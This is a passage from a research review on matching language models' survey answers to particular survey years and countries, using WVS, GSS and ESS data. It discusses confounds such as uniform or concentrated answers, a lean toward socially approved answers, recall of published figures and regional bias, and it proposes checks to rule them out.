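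The estimates turned sharply enough in seven cases, and in four of those they also covered enough distance: Japan for Claude and GPT-5.5, Indonesia for GPT-5.5, and Jordan for Gemini. In Zimbabwe, Claude's estimates turned 150 degrees at the right wave but covered only 19% of the distance. Qwen's estimates never turned sharply.

Even the seven sharp turns are weak evidence. If two consecutive steps pointed in random directions, they would form an angle of at least 120 degrees a third of the time, which would give eight sharp turns in 24 cases. The models' steps tend to follow the general trend, so a fair baseline would be lower than eight, but the study does not provide one.

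### Two years, one estimate

Saha and colleagues found the same lack of movement in individual questions. They asked for separate estimates for the oldest and newest years of each pair, then checked which year's real answers were closer to each estimate. Their results cover pairs with at least a moderate change in opinion.

In 80% to 87% of these pairs, both estimates were closer to the same year. For example, a model's estimates for 1999 and 2022 might both be closer to the 1999 answers. Each estimate was closer to its own year in only 9% to 15% of pairs, and each was closer to the other year in 4% to 6%. These last two outcomes should be about equally common if naming the year had no useful effect. Correct matches were two to three times as common as reversed ones, so naming the year helped somewhat.

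The models often gave the same estimate for both years. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 56% of pairs with a moderate change and 33% of pairs with a very strong change. GPT-5.4 did so least often, in 16% and 10% respectively.

When the estimates did differ, they captured a smaller share of larger changes. The median share was 38% to 50% for strong changes and 26% to 40% for very strong ones. Sampling error makes some survey changes look larger than they were, which lowers these shares a little. But the typical sampling difference of 0.016 is far below the 0.10 threshold for a strong change, so sampling error can't explain most of the shortfall.

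On one question about the importance of religion, Llama-3.3-70B made different errors for different countries. It predicted a change in the right direction but too small for the United States, no change for Australia, a change in the wrong direction for India, and too large a change for South Korea.

Saha and colleagues also counted how often both estimates were accurate, meaning within 0.10 of the real answers. This happened in 54% to 80% of stable pairs but only 10% to 20% of pairs with very strong changes. They then used the model's undated estimate for both years.

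| Change in opinion | Both years accurate, dated estimates | Both years accurate, one undated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| Moderate | 44–66% | 48–68% |
| Strong | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| Very strong | 10–20% | 0% |

Ignoring the year gave better results for stable and moderate pairs, about three quarters of the data. Dated estimates were better only when opinion had changed a lot. The zero in the last row follows from the thresholds, because a single estimate can be within 0.10 of two sets of answers only if they are at most 0.20 apart, and a very strong change starts at 0.20. Dated estimates could get those pairs right only by changing with the year, and they changed enough in 10% to 20% of them.

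### Naming an old year sometimes helps, naming a recent one rarely does

Both 2026 studies tested whether adding a year brought an estimate closer to the real answers for that year. Daryani and colleagues did this only for each country's latest survey. The average improvement ranged from −0.005 to 0.009 map units, which is effectively zero.

Saha and colleagues tested both the older and the newer year in each pair. Across all questions, naming the year improved estimates about as often as it worsened them. For pairs with a very strong change between the two years, however, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 in all six models. Naming the newer year for the same pairs changed the average error by no more than 0.005 in either direction.

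This difference is the opposite of what lag would produce. If a model described the public of ten or fifteen years ago when given no year, naming a recent year should correct its estimate and naming an old one should change little. The dated estimate was also identical to the undated one more often for newer years. For GPT-4o, the two matched in 50% of cases for the newer year and 34% for the older one.

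When a prompt gives no year, the models seem to produce answers close to their estimates for recent years. Those estimates may still be out of date. A model could rely on an outdated picture of Canadian attitudes whether or not the prompt says 2022. Or the error may be unrelated to time. For example, a model may attribute moderate views to too many people. Neither study's results can distinguish between these explanations.

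### Family questions are easier to date than political ones

The models followed change better on some topics than on others. Saha and colleagues combined strong and very strong changes to get enough pairs, then averaged the results over the six models.

| Topic | Survey | Both years accurate after a large change |
|---|---|---|
| Family | ISSP | 40% |
| Health | ISSP | 30% |
| Life priorities and wellbeing | WVS | 30% |
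| Gender roles and family | WVS | 30% |
| Work orientations | ISSP | 25% |
| Role of government | ISSP | 22% |
| Social inequality | ISSP | 20% |
| Work, economy and technology | WVS | 19% |
| Democracy and political engagement | WVS | 17% |

The models predicted the right direction of change in 94% of the ISSP family pairs and 82% of those on life priorities. For democracy, social inequality and work orientations, they were right only 45% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. The average change among these pairs was largest for family in the ISSP, so larger changes do not explain why the models did worse on those three topics. The health result is less impressive than it looks, because the changes on health were the smallest.

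Models also have some knowledge of political attitudes. When opinion on democracy was stable, both estimates were accurate in 71% of pairs, the second-best result of any WVS topic. The topics probably differ because views on family life have often moved in one direction for decades, and people have written a great deal about that change, while views on democracy or inequality can rise and fall with events in a particular country.

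For era-matching, a date based on family questions is therefore better supported than one based on political questions. Averaging a single date over all topics would mix questions where the models follow the trend with questions where they apparently don't. Results were also better after large changes in Western countries than after large changes in most other countries.

### The General Social Survey has predictions but no dates

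No published study seems to have identified the GSS year that a language model's answers most resemble, even though the survey's frequent rounds would allow a more precise date than the WVS. Researchers have instead used the GSS to test predictions.

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) estimated how people would have answered General Social Survey (GSS) questions in years when the survey did not ask them, which they call retrodiction. Most GSS questions do not appear in every round, and questions about a social change often enter the survey only after the change has attracted attention.

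The system predicts whether a particular respondent would agree with a statement in a particular year. It represents the question, the respondent and the year each as a list of 50 numbers, then combines the lists to estimate the probability of agreement. The language model Alpaca-7B supplies only the list for the question, based on its wording. The system learns the other two from GSS answers given between 1972 and 2021. It then applies survey weights to the individual predictions to produce an estimate for the whole population.

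Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding some General Social Survey (GSS) answers and having it predict them, and by comparing its estimates for missing years with other organisations' polls. It performed strongly on both tests, but only modestly well on questions for which it had seen no answers from any year. They also used it to trace when support for same-sex marriage began to rise.

These results do not show which era Alpaca-7B resembles, because the system receives the year as an input and learns from the survey answers how opinion changed. What the language model had already learned about public opinion contributes little. The contrast with the WVS studies still suggests that a system can follow changes in opinion well when it learns from dated answers. Ordinary models learn mostly from text, in which the date of an opinion is often unclear or missing.

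One model's predictions could in principle fill in answers for years when NORC didn't ask a GSS question, before someone matches another model to the series. The match would then depend partly on the first model's predictions, so it would be safer to use only the years in which NORC asked the question.

Forecasting tests have a similar limitation. A researcher gives a language model a question's past GSS percentages and asks for the figure in a later year. Good forecasts show that the model can extend a series of numbers, which a simple trend line can also do, but not what the model would have estimated without the series.

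### How the results fit together

Liu and colleagues and Daryani and colleagues disagree mostly because of the statistics they reported. Both found that the newest wave fit best when they averaged over countries. The lag appears only in the country-by-country matches, which Liu and colleagues did not report.

The studies that counted matches also found that the newest year was nearest more often than a random choice would predict, by 5 to 7 points in Saha and colleagues and by 6 to 28 points in Daryani and colleagues. All three studies therefore suggest that models' attitudes resemble recent opinion, although Liu and colleagues' evidence is weaker because of how they chose countries.

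It is harder to say whether the models are also somewhat behind. The results for Gemini and Qwen can be explained without assuming that they are. In the earlier simulation, a model that was up to date on average but made large errors matched the newest wave 60% of the time and had an average lag of about four years. The results for Gemini (56% and 4.5 years) and Qwen (58% and 4.7 years) are close to that.

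Claude and GPT-5.5 fit that explanation less well. If opinion moves steadily in one direction and a model's errors are equally likely to fall on either side of the newest wave, that wave should be nearest at least half the time, however large the errors are. It was nearest for only 36% of countries with Claude and 42% with GPT-5.5. But with 36 countries, a result as low as Claude's would occur about 7% of the time even if the true rate were 50%. Claude's tendency to place countries close together could also lower its share.

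The results for individual questions raise the same doubt with far more data. Where three or more years were available, Llama matched the newest year only 36% of the time, and over thousands of cases chance can't explain a result so far below 50%. Either its estimates lean towards older opinion, or answers to many of these questions did not move steadily in one direction. The second explanation is plausible because small changes and reversals are common, but telling which is right would require results for questions with large, steady trends.

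The evidence therefore supports a lean towards recent opinion, but not a specific lag in years. No two of the three studies dated the same model, so we can't check whether a different method would give a model the same date. The closest case is DeepSeek-V3, which Saha and colleagues dated but Liu and colleagues left out of their comparison across waves because too few countries passed their filter.

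## Ruling out matches that have nothing to do with time

Matching a model to its nearest survey wave always produces a date, even when its answers carry no information about any period. Suppose 20% of a country supported a policy in 1990, 45% in 2005 and 70% in 2020. A model that splits its answers 50/50 is 30 points from the first figure, 5 from the second and 20 from the third. Its nearest wave is 2005, even if the even split doesn't reflect a view on the policy.

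### Evenly spread answers

Early language models often answered this way. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government household survey, to 43 models and read the token probabilities of the answer labels. Because the models tended to favour the option labelled "A", the study averaged the results over different orders of the options. For models with only pretraining, the averages were close to an even spread on every question. This was true of the question about sex, which divides the public almost in half, and also of the question about giving birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

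Models with later training gave answers that varied more between questions but were not generally closer to the public's. GPT-4 resembled real respondents more than any other model did, but its answers were closer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This also made the models seem most similar to the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used and in international surveys, including the WVS. In the Pew data, people over 65 had the least even answers of any age group, which may be why the 2023 models matched them so badly. Comparisons across waves have the same weakness, because evenly spread answers will most closely match the wave in which the public was most divided.

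Newer models do better, at least when they write out a distribution of answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and scored 45 models on how closely they matched them, where 0 means no better than choosing every option equally often and 100 means a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, but ten models scored below 0.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 59 economic questions that Pew asked Americans in 2019. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better. For the sampled answers, each model replied in its own words, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the answer options.

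| | Stated distribution | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | Not tested |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, with later training | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining only | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3 14B, with later training | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3 14B, pretraining only | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Olmo 3 7B, with later training | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining only | 0.278 | 0.248 |
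| Evenly spread answers | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The stated distributions from Claude Opus 4.6 were about half as far from the public's answers as an even spread was. Those from the smallest Olmo model were slightly further away than an even spread, so small models still have the problem from 2023.

A larger model's estimate may still be pulled partway towards an even spread. In the opening example, suppose a model has learned that support is now 70% but answers 60%, halfway between that and 50%. The nearest wave is still 2020, but interpolation gives 2014. The nearest wave changes to 2005 only if the answer is pulled more than five eighths of the way from 70% to 50%.

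Another possibility, raised by Grief-Albert and colleagues, is that models blend the opinions of several periods. A model that averaged the three surveys in the example would answer 45% and match 2005 exactly, even though it drew on all three years equally. Such a model would also give much the same estimate whichever year the prompt named, as many models did in the tests by Saha and colleagues.

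Evenly spread answers lean towards secular-rational and self-expression values on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Under the scoring rules of Daryani and colleagues, someone who answers at random would score about 0.41 towards secular-rational values and 0.17 towards self-expression (this calculation is not in their paper), slightly further from the centre than the average country. Random answers would put the importance of God at 5.5 out of 10, for example, well below the real average. Since most countries have moved towards secular and self-expression values, a pull towards evenly spread answers would make a model's picture of a more traditional country look too recent.

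### Answers piled on one option

The sampled answers in the table have the opposite fault. Models trained beyond pretraining were much further from the public than an even spread of answers was, because their replies were too alike. Measured by shared word pairs, their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as those from the versions with only pretraining. Making the output more random did not solve the problem.

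Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found extreme concentration in a newer model's predictions. They asked three models to predict how 340 people in the 2022 GSS had answered, given six characteristics of each person, such as age, education and party. On whether vaccines are safe, 26% of the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. On confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini put 86% of people in the middle category and 5% in the most confident category, which 43% of the respondents had chosen.

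Answers predicted from a few personal characteristics normally vary somewhat less than people's real answers. A simple statistical model with the same information produced 71% of the real variance on the first question and 83% on the second. GPT-5.4-mini produced about a quarter on both.

When a model's answers cluster on a few options, they tend to match the survey wave in which the public agreed most. The next table uses invented figures for three policies to show how both faults can produce a match with any date.

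| Support in 1990, 2005 and 2020 | Nearest year for a 50/50 split | Nearest year if every answer is the 2020 majority view |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 45%, 70% | 2005 | 2020 |
| 55%, 70%, 85% | 1990 | 2020 |
| 85%, 70%, 55% | 2020 | 1990 |

Later training can therefore change the estimated date without changing what a model has learned about any period. Hu and colleagues found that this training improves estimates on questions where people mostly agree and worsens them where people are divided. If a country has moved from agreement to division, a model may fit the older survey wave better for that reason alone.

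### Socially approved answers

Models also tend to favour socially approved answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared three models with respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey about politics and voting. They labelled the socially approved answer to each of nine questions and measured how much more the models favoured it than the respondents did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B.

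The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the lean toward it could be partly political. The lean was also not universal, since Llama-3.1-70B supported gay marriage less often than the respondents did.

This lean makes a model look up to date, or even ahead of the public, where opinion has moved towards the approved answer, and old where opinion has moved away from it. In Bangladesh, for example, support for army rule rose between 1996 and 2018, and answers that contain no information about the country can match either year. A model that always answered "very bad" to the question about army rule would be at a distance of 0.13 from the 1996 public and 0.38 from the 2018 public, so it would match 1996. Evenly spread answers would be 0.37 from 1996 and 0.12 from 2018, so they would match 2018.

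When Chapala and colleagues asked how "this respondent" would answer, instead of what "you" think, the lean fell reliably for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Population-estimate prompts already ask about other people, so they may be less affected by the lean, but rewording an own-answer prompt this way would turn it into a different kind of question. Asking for sincerity is not a substitute, since GPT-4.1-mini's answers moved further from the public's when the researchers told it that nobody would judge them.

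### Recall of published results

A model may also match a wave because its training text included that wave's results. Survey organisations publish percentages by question, country and year, and news reports and academic papers repeat them. A remembered figure is as good as any other correct one for estimating opinion in that year, but it can distort an estimate of which era the model's attitudes resemble. One widely quoted table from 2006 could make 2006 the nearest wave on a question even if the rest of what the model learned about the country comes from a different period.

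Hu and colleagues argue that asking for a whole distribution of answers largely avoids this risk. The argument is less convincing for repeated surveys, because their published tables contain those distributions.

The simplest check is to turn off web search and ask the model for the published percentages, naming the survey, country and year. If its answers are within a percentage point on many questions, the figures were probably in its training text. A failure is less informative, because figures in the training text could influence an estimate even if the model cannot reproduce them. The tests with dated prompts are some evidence against widespread recall. If models could retrieve the published tables, naming the survey year should have improved their estimates far more than it did.

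A stronger test uses results that cannot have been in the model's training data. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a non-public experiment from 2010 on how South Koreans buy instant noodles. The models reproduced the broad differences between the experimental conditions reasonably well, but none predicted the quantity people bought better than a baseline that used the same overall human distribution for every condition. This suggests that models may perform poorly without published results to draw on, although buying noodles is very different from holding an opinion on abortion. The experiment also cannot show whether the models would have done better if the data had been public.

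Another approach compares results from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, did this with surveys of staff in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks. They asked seven models to estimate the results for each available year from 2017 to 2025. If the models were recalling published figures, their estimates should have become less accurate after the cutoff. Accuracy was low in every year and did not drop after the cutoff, and the estimates did not follow changes in the real answers. This is only weak evidence against recall, because accuracy was already too low to fall much.

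New WVS and GSS data will soon allow a better test of attitudes. Researchers can record a fixed model version's estimates now and compare them with wave 8 and the 2026 GSS when those data appear. They should also extend a trend line from the earlier waves, since opinion may have changed unexpectedly. If the model's error rises much more than the trend line's on the new data, the model probably relied on published results for the older waves. Researchers should also check that no national team published wave 8 figures before the model's cutoff.

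### How attitudes go together

Even a genuine match on every question doesn't capture how people in an era combined their views. In this invented example, half the public is religious and half opposes abortion in both years.

| | Religious, opposes abortion | Religious, accepts abortion | Not religious, opposes abortion | Not religious, accepts abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
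| 2020 | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

Comparing one question at a time finds no difference between 1990 and 2020, so a model that answered 50% to both the religion and abortion questions would match both years perfectly. But the correlation between being religious and opposing abortion rights rises from 0.2 in 1990 to 0.8 in 2020, which means that religious and non-religious people go from often agreeing about abortion to rarely agreeing.

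A model can match a population's average answers without combining answers the way people in that population do. In Libovický's tests, the set-up that brought Mistral closest to the American averages left the correlations between its answers less like those of Americans than Llama's were.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) asked six models to answer 100 questions as people with given characteristics. They then compared whole sets of answers to measure how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. Their score focuses on the real respondents the simulation covers worst. A score of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

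| | WVS wave 7, United States | ANES 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical simulation that keeps the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

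In the third row, a simulated person's view on religion has no connection to their view on anything else, yet all six models did worse than this simulation. The statistical simulations had an advantage because they used the real answers. But in the last row, the models also had the real percentages and still did worse than the simulation that kept the links between questions. In a smaller test on the ANES, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than separate draws, but neither did as well as the simulation that kept those links.

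Some correlation scores would miss this. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among people in the same demographic group does not change one published score. On the WVS, separate draws scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the real sample. Detecting the problem requires calculating the correlations across individual respondents, as Libovický did.

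No published study seems to have looked for a model's nearest wave by calculating the correlations in each wave and comparing them with the model's. The result would mean little unless the model was about as close to one wave as human populations are to each other, and the models Libovický tested were not. A researcher who asks the model to state distributions could instead ask what share of religious and of non-religious people in a country oppose abortion, and compare both figures with each wave.

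### A procedure for testing a match

Questions on which opinion moved in opposite directions can expose a model's constant lean toward approved answers. Suppose that in 1990, 2005 and 2020, support for one policy was 20%, 45% and 70%, while support for another was 70%, 45% and 20%. If a model's attitudes match 2005 but it adds 15 points to the approved answer, which is support in both cases, it will answer 60% to both questions. Interpolation then gives 2014 for the first and 1996 for the second. The average is still 2005, but the 18-year gap shows that something other than time is affecting the answers. Someone who used only the first question would find 2020 to be the nearest wave and wrongly conclude that the model's attitudes were current.

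Daryani and colleagues ran related checks using shuffled steps and countries that reversed direction, but they were testing whether estimates for given dates follow change. The five checks below test the date assigned to a model based on its responses to prompts that give no date or ask for its own answer.

1. **Date a uniform respondent.** Give every answer option the same share and run the whole calculation again. Then group the questions by the year this imaginary respondent matches, and date the model separately in each group. The match fails if the model's date changes with the uniform respondent's, or if the model is no closer to its nearest wave than an even spread is.

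2. **Shuffle the years.** Randomly swap the year labels on each question's waves, find the winning year again and record its lead. Repeat this 1,000 times. The match fails if more than 5% of the shuffled runs produce a lead as large as the real one. With 60 unrelated questions and three waves, for example, the winning wave would have to be nearest on at least 29 questions. Related questions tend to share errors, so all the questions on a topic should get the same swap.

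3. **Compare questions that moved in opposite directions.** Date the questions on which opinion moved towards the approved answer separately from those on which it moved away. Do the same for questions on which the public became more divided and those on which it became more united. The match fails if the dates differ by more than their uncertainty allows.

4. **Hold out some questions.** Choose the year using some topics and test it on the others. The match fails if the chosen year has no lead on the held-out topics.

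5. **Use figures the model cannot have read.** New survey data are best. For older waves, the researcher can use the individual survey records to calculate percentages for groups that no report is likely to have covered, such as unmarried women over 50 without a degree, as long as enough of them answered. The prompt should then ask about the same group. The match fails if it appears only with published figures.

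## Telling an era from a region

A model can pass these checks and still be given the wrong date, because its answers may resemble those of people in another country. Many countries have moved towards secular and self-expression values in recent decades, and north-western Europe holds these values more strongly than most of the world. A model with Swedish attitudes can therefore seem to have the attitudes of Americans at a later date.

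Suppose a score from 0 to 1 summarizes these values. In this invented example, the score rises from 0.40 in 2000 to 0.55 in 2020 in the United States, and from 0.60 to 0.75 in Sweden. Both countries gain 0.0075 a year, so the gap of 0.20 between them equals almost 27 years of change. A model that scores 0.62 matches Sweden in about 2003, or the United States in about 2029 if the US trend continues. The score alone cannot show whether the model resembles an earlier Sweden or a later United States.

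A blend of the two countries could give the same result. A model would also score 0.62 if 65% of its picture of America came from Americans of 2020 and 35% from Swedes of 2020. Blending can also hide a lag. In 2010 America stood at 0.475 and Sweden at 0.675, so a model trained only on data up to 2010 that gave Sweden 37.5% of the weight would score 0.55, the American figure for 2020.

### Which countries models resemble

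In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, among 107 countries and territories on a map of the two value dimensions. The map appears in EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*. Daryani and colleagues cite that work and other early studies as evidence that models often resemble Americans and people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also cite Atari and colleagues (2023), who found that models' answers to psychological tests came closest to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations.

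Newer models show a similar pattern within Europe. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The survey began in 2002, and this round covered 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked the models for their own answers, in English, asking each question 20 times and keeping the most common answer. They then measured how close each respondent's answers were to the model's and averaged the results by country.

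Across the ten models, answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians. Scandinavian and central European countries generally had high similarity scores, while some Balkan and Baltic countries had low ones. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.0896 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single characteristic, such as education or religion.

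Sweden might score well only because its population differs from Bulgaria's, for example by having more graduates. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics. The reweighting reduced the spread between countries by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual scores.

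Country mattered less on the survey's 21 questions about basic personal values, such as wealth, safety and adventure, than on its other questions, which cover subjects such as climate change, gender equality and trust in institutions. This was true at least for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. A researcher who dates a model using questions on public issues should therefore expect a larger regional effect than one who uses questions on personal values.

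The pattern may partly reflect how people use answer scales. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the middle option, which tends to be closer to the answers of people who avoid extremes. Wightman and colleagues compared the results with those of a hypothetical model that always picks the midpoint, and concluded that a preference for the middle may contribute to their main findings but doesn't explain them. The score also tends to penalise divided countries, because no single answer can be close to everyone in them. Since the study used only one round of the survey, it shows which place the models resemble but not which year.

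A high score for a country can also mean only that the country is close to the world average. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, and it was also unusually close to Slovakia and Mongolia. These four countries have little in common. The average of all human answers matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia even better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the model's closeness to them is weak evidence that they influenced it. The model matched some rich countries better than the world average did, which is better evidence of regional influence.

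Naming a country in the prompt removes much of this problem. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, the four models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 map units from a country's latest survey when the prompt named no country, and 0.15 to 0.24 when it did. The remaining errors still had a direction. In the table, a positive number means a model placed countries too far towards secular-rational or self-expression values. The last column, which is not from the paper, converts the second error into years for a country moving along that axis at 0.13 units a decade, the minimum speed the study required for dating.

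| | Secular-rational error | Self-expression error | Self-expression error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.047 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.049 | 0.043 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.046 | 0.085 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.067 | 0.118 | 9 |

These errors are as large in years as some of the lags the study reports, although the same error would equal fewer years in a country where attitudes change faster. A lean towards self-expression can also make a real lag look smaller, as with Qwen's matches to the newest wave.

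Only Qwen leans in both of the directions that distinguish north-western Europe. Claude and GPT-5.5 lean towards self-expression but slightly towards tradition, which would better fit a pull towards the United States, since it is unusually religious for a rich country. Correcting every model for a Swedish bias would therefore be a mistake.

Accuracy also varies a lot by region. Averaged over the four models, the error was 0.09 for Iran but 0.31 for Taiwan, 0.34 for Japan, 0.35 for South Korea and 0.40 for Thailand. Dates for the last four are less reliable because the models' answers are far from all the recent evidence about them.

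The amount of text available in a country's language may explain some differences in accuracy. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, asked two OpenAI models to answer 94 questions from wave 7 of the WVS as a citizen of a given country would, in that country's language. They tested 21 pairs of country and language. A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4-turbo. Languages with many websites also tend to belong to rich countries, so the correlation doesn't show that text is the cause. A shortage of text also can't explain the large errors for Japan and South Korea, whose languages are well represented online.

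### The language of the prompt

Writing the prompt in English can be enough to make a model's answers reflect the attitudes of another country. When Liu and colleagues wrote prompts in the language of the survey, their models' answers moved closer to those of the Chinese and German publics, but the gain varied by country. The table shows the average similarity for eight models.

| | English, no country named | Survey language, no country named | English, country named | Survey language, country named |
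|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

Prompting in Vietnamese improved the match with Vietnam much more than naming the country in English did, but prompting in Spanish barely improved the match with Uruguay. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish prompt produces the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries, so it gives little information about any one of them.

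Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, reached a different conclusion. They put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. Giving the instruction in English brought answers closer to the relevant country's survey results than changing the language did, and doing both worked no better. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

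The two studies may disagree partly because Bulté and Rigouts Terryn had the models choose one answer, while Liu and colleagues had them write percentages for a population. A model might describe Vietnamese opinion more accurately in Vietnamese without changing the answer it gives for itself. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe the models' answers as fairly neutral on most topics but progressive on some, such as social tolerance. Such answers could resemble one country's on tolerance and a very different country's on everything else.

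Language also affects models' responses outside surveys. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged a case of depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist when they read about it in English instead of Chinese.

Translation can also change the question. In English, one WVS item is the statement that when a mother works for pay, the children suffer. A translator who checked the questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues noted that the Vietnamese version refers to a mother who spends too much time working. More people would probably agree with the Vietnamese version. A model that correctly estimated Vietnamese opinion on the English statement could therefore match a later wave than it should. Repeating the translation in every wave keeps the human trend consistent, but it doesn't remove this gap between the model and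 the public.

A good check is to run the match twice, once in English and once in the exact wording that respondents heard. If the nearest wave changes, the estimated date depends on the language. Where several countries share a language, the prompt also needs to name the country.

### Countries have not all followed the same path

In the simplest account of modernisation, every country's values go through the same changes, but some countries are further ahead. If that were true, Sweden in 2003 and America in 2029 would hold the same values, and researchers could not tell which of them a model resembled.

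Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values have become more alike, using 40 questions from all seven waves of the WVS and 76 countries with data from more than one wave. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation between countries rose by 141% from the first wave to the last. The biggest increases were on questions about tolerance and obedience, where averages changed a lot in rich Western countries but stayed fairly stable in Asia and Africa.

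Attitudes can change differently even in countries that grow richer at a similar pace. Those in Canada and Hong Kong did, although GDP per person in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020.

| | Canada, about 2000 | Canada, about 2020 | Hong Kong, about 2000 | Hong Kong, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable, 0–1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
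| Children should learn responsibility | 53% | 47% | 19% | 52% |

The years for Hong Kong are approximate, because the coverage list in Daryani and colleagues dates its interviews to 2005, 2014 and 2018. The table also contains a real case of the confound, since Hong Kong in the latest survey looks very much like Canada two decades earlier on these two questions. A model that answered 0.46 and 52% would fit both, and only other questions could distinguish them.

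Some countries have moved away from Western attitudes. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality for children fell from 39% in the country's first WVS survey to 18% in the latest, while in Pakistan the share rose from 32% to 49%. If a model's estimates for Pakistan are biased toward Australian attitudes, its estimate might be 25%, which is closest to the oldest Pakistani survey. Pakistani opinion on divorce moved slightly toward Australia's, from 0.10 to 0.15, so on that question the same bias would make the newest survey the closest match.

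Researchers can therefore also use the earlier check, on questions whose answers moved in opposite directions, to detect regional bias if they sort the trends by whether answers moved towards or away from those given in north-western Europe.

| Human trend | Model with an old picture of the country | Model with a bias towards north-western Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Towards north-western Europe | Looks old | Looks current or ahead |
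| Away from north-western Europe | Looks old | Looks old |

The test needs enough trends that move away from north-western Europe. These are scarce on the map, and even the six countries that reversed did so for only part of the period. There are more such trends in the answers to single questions, such as the one on obedience in Pakistan, than in the movements of whole countries.

Divergence between countries makes it easier in principle to tell a place from a time, because one country's past no longer looks like another's present on every question. But on the questions whose answers changed most, most of the divergence had happened by wave 5 and the differences then levelled off, so comparisons that use only waves 5 to 7 benefit less. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries have become more alike. Researchers may therefore be able to tell that a model's attitudes resemble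 Scandinavia's, but not whether they are closer to Sweden's or Norway's.

### Separating the country from the year

Comparing a model with one country's past, as both 2026 studies did, keeps differences between countries out of the survey figures but not out of the model's answers. In the opening example, comparing the model with American surveys alone would still place it at 2029.

Adding questions on which the two countries changed differently makes it possible to tell an era from a region. In the next table, the first question is the opening example. On the second, which is also invented, the score falls from 0.40 to 0.30 in the United States and rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in Sweden.

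| What the model resembles | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, about 2029 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Sweden, about 2003 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 65% United States and 35% Sweden, both 2020 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

All three explanations predict the same answer to question 1, but their predictions for question 2 are far apart.

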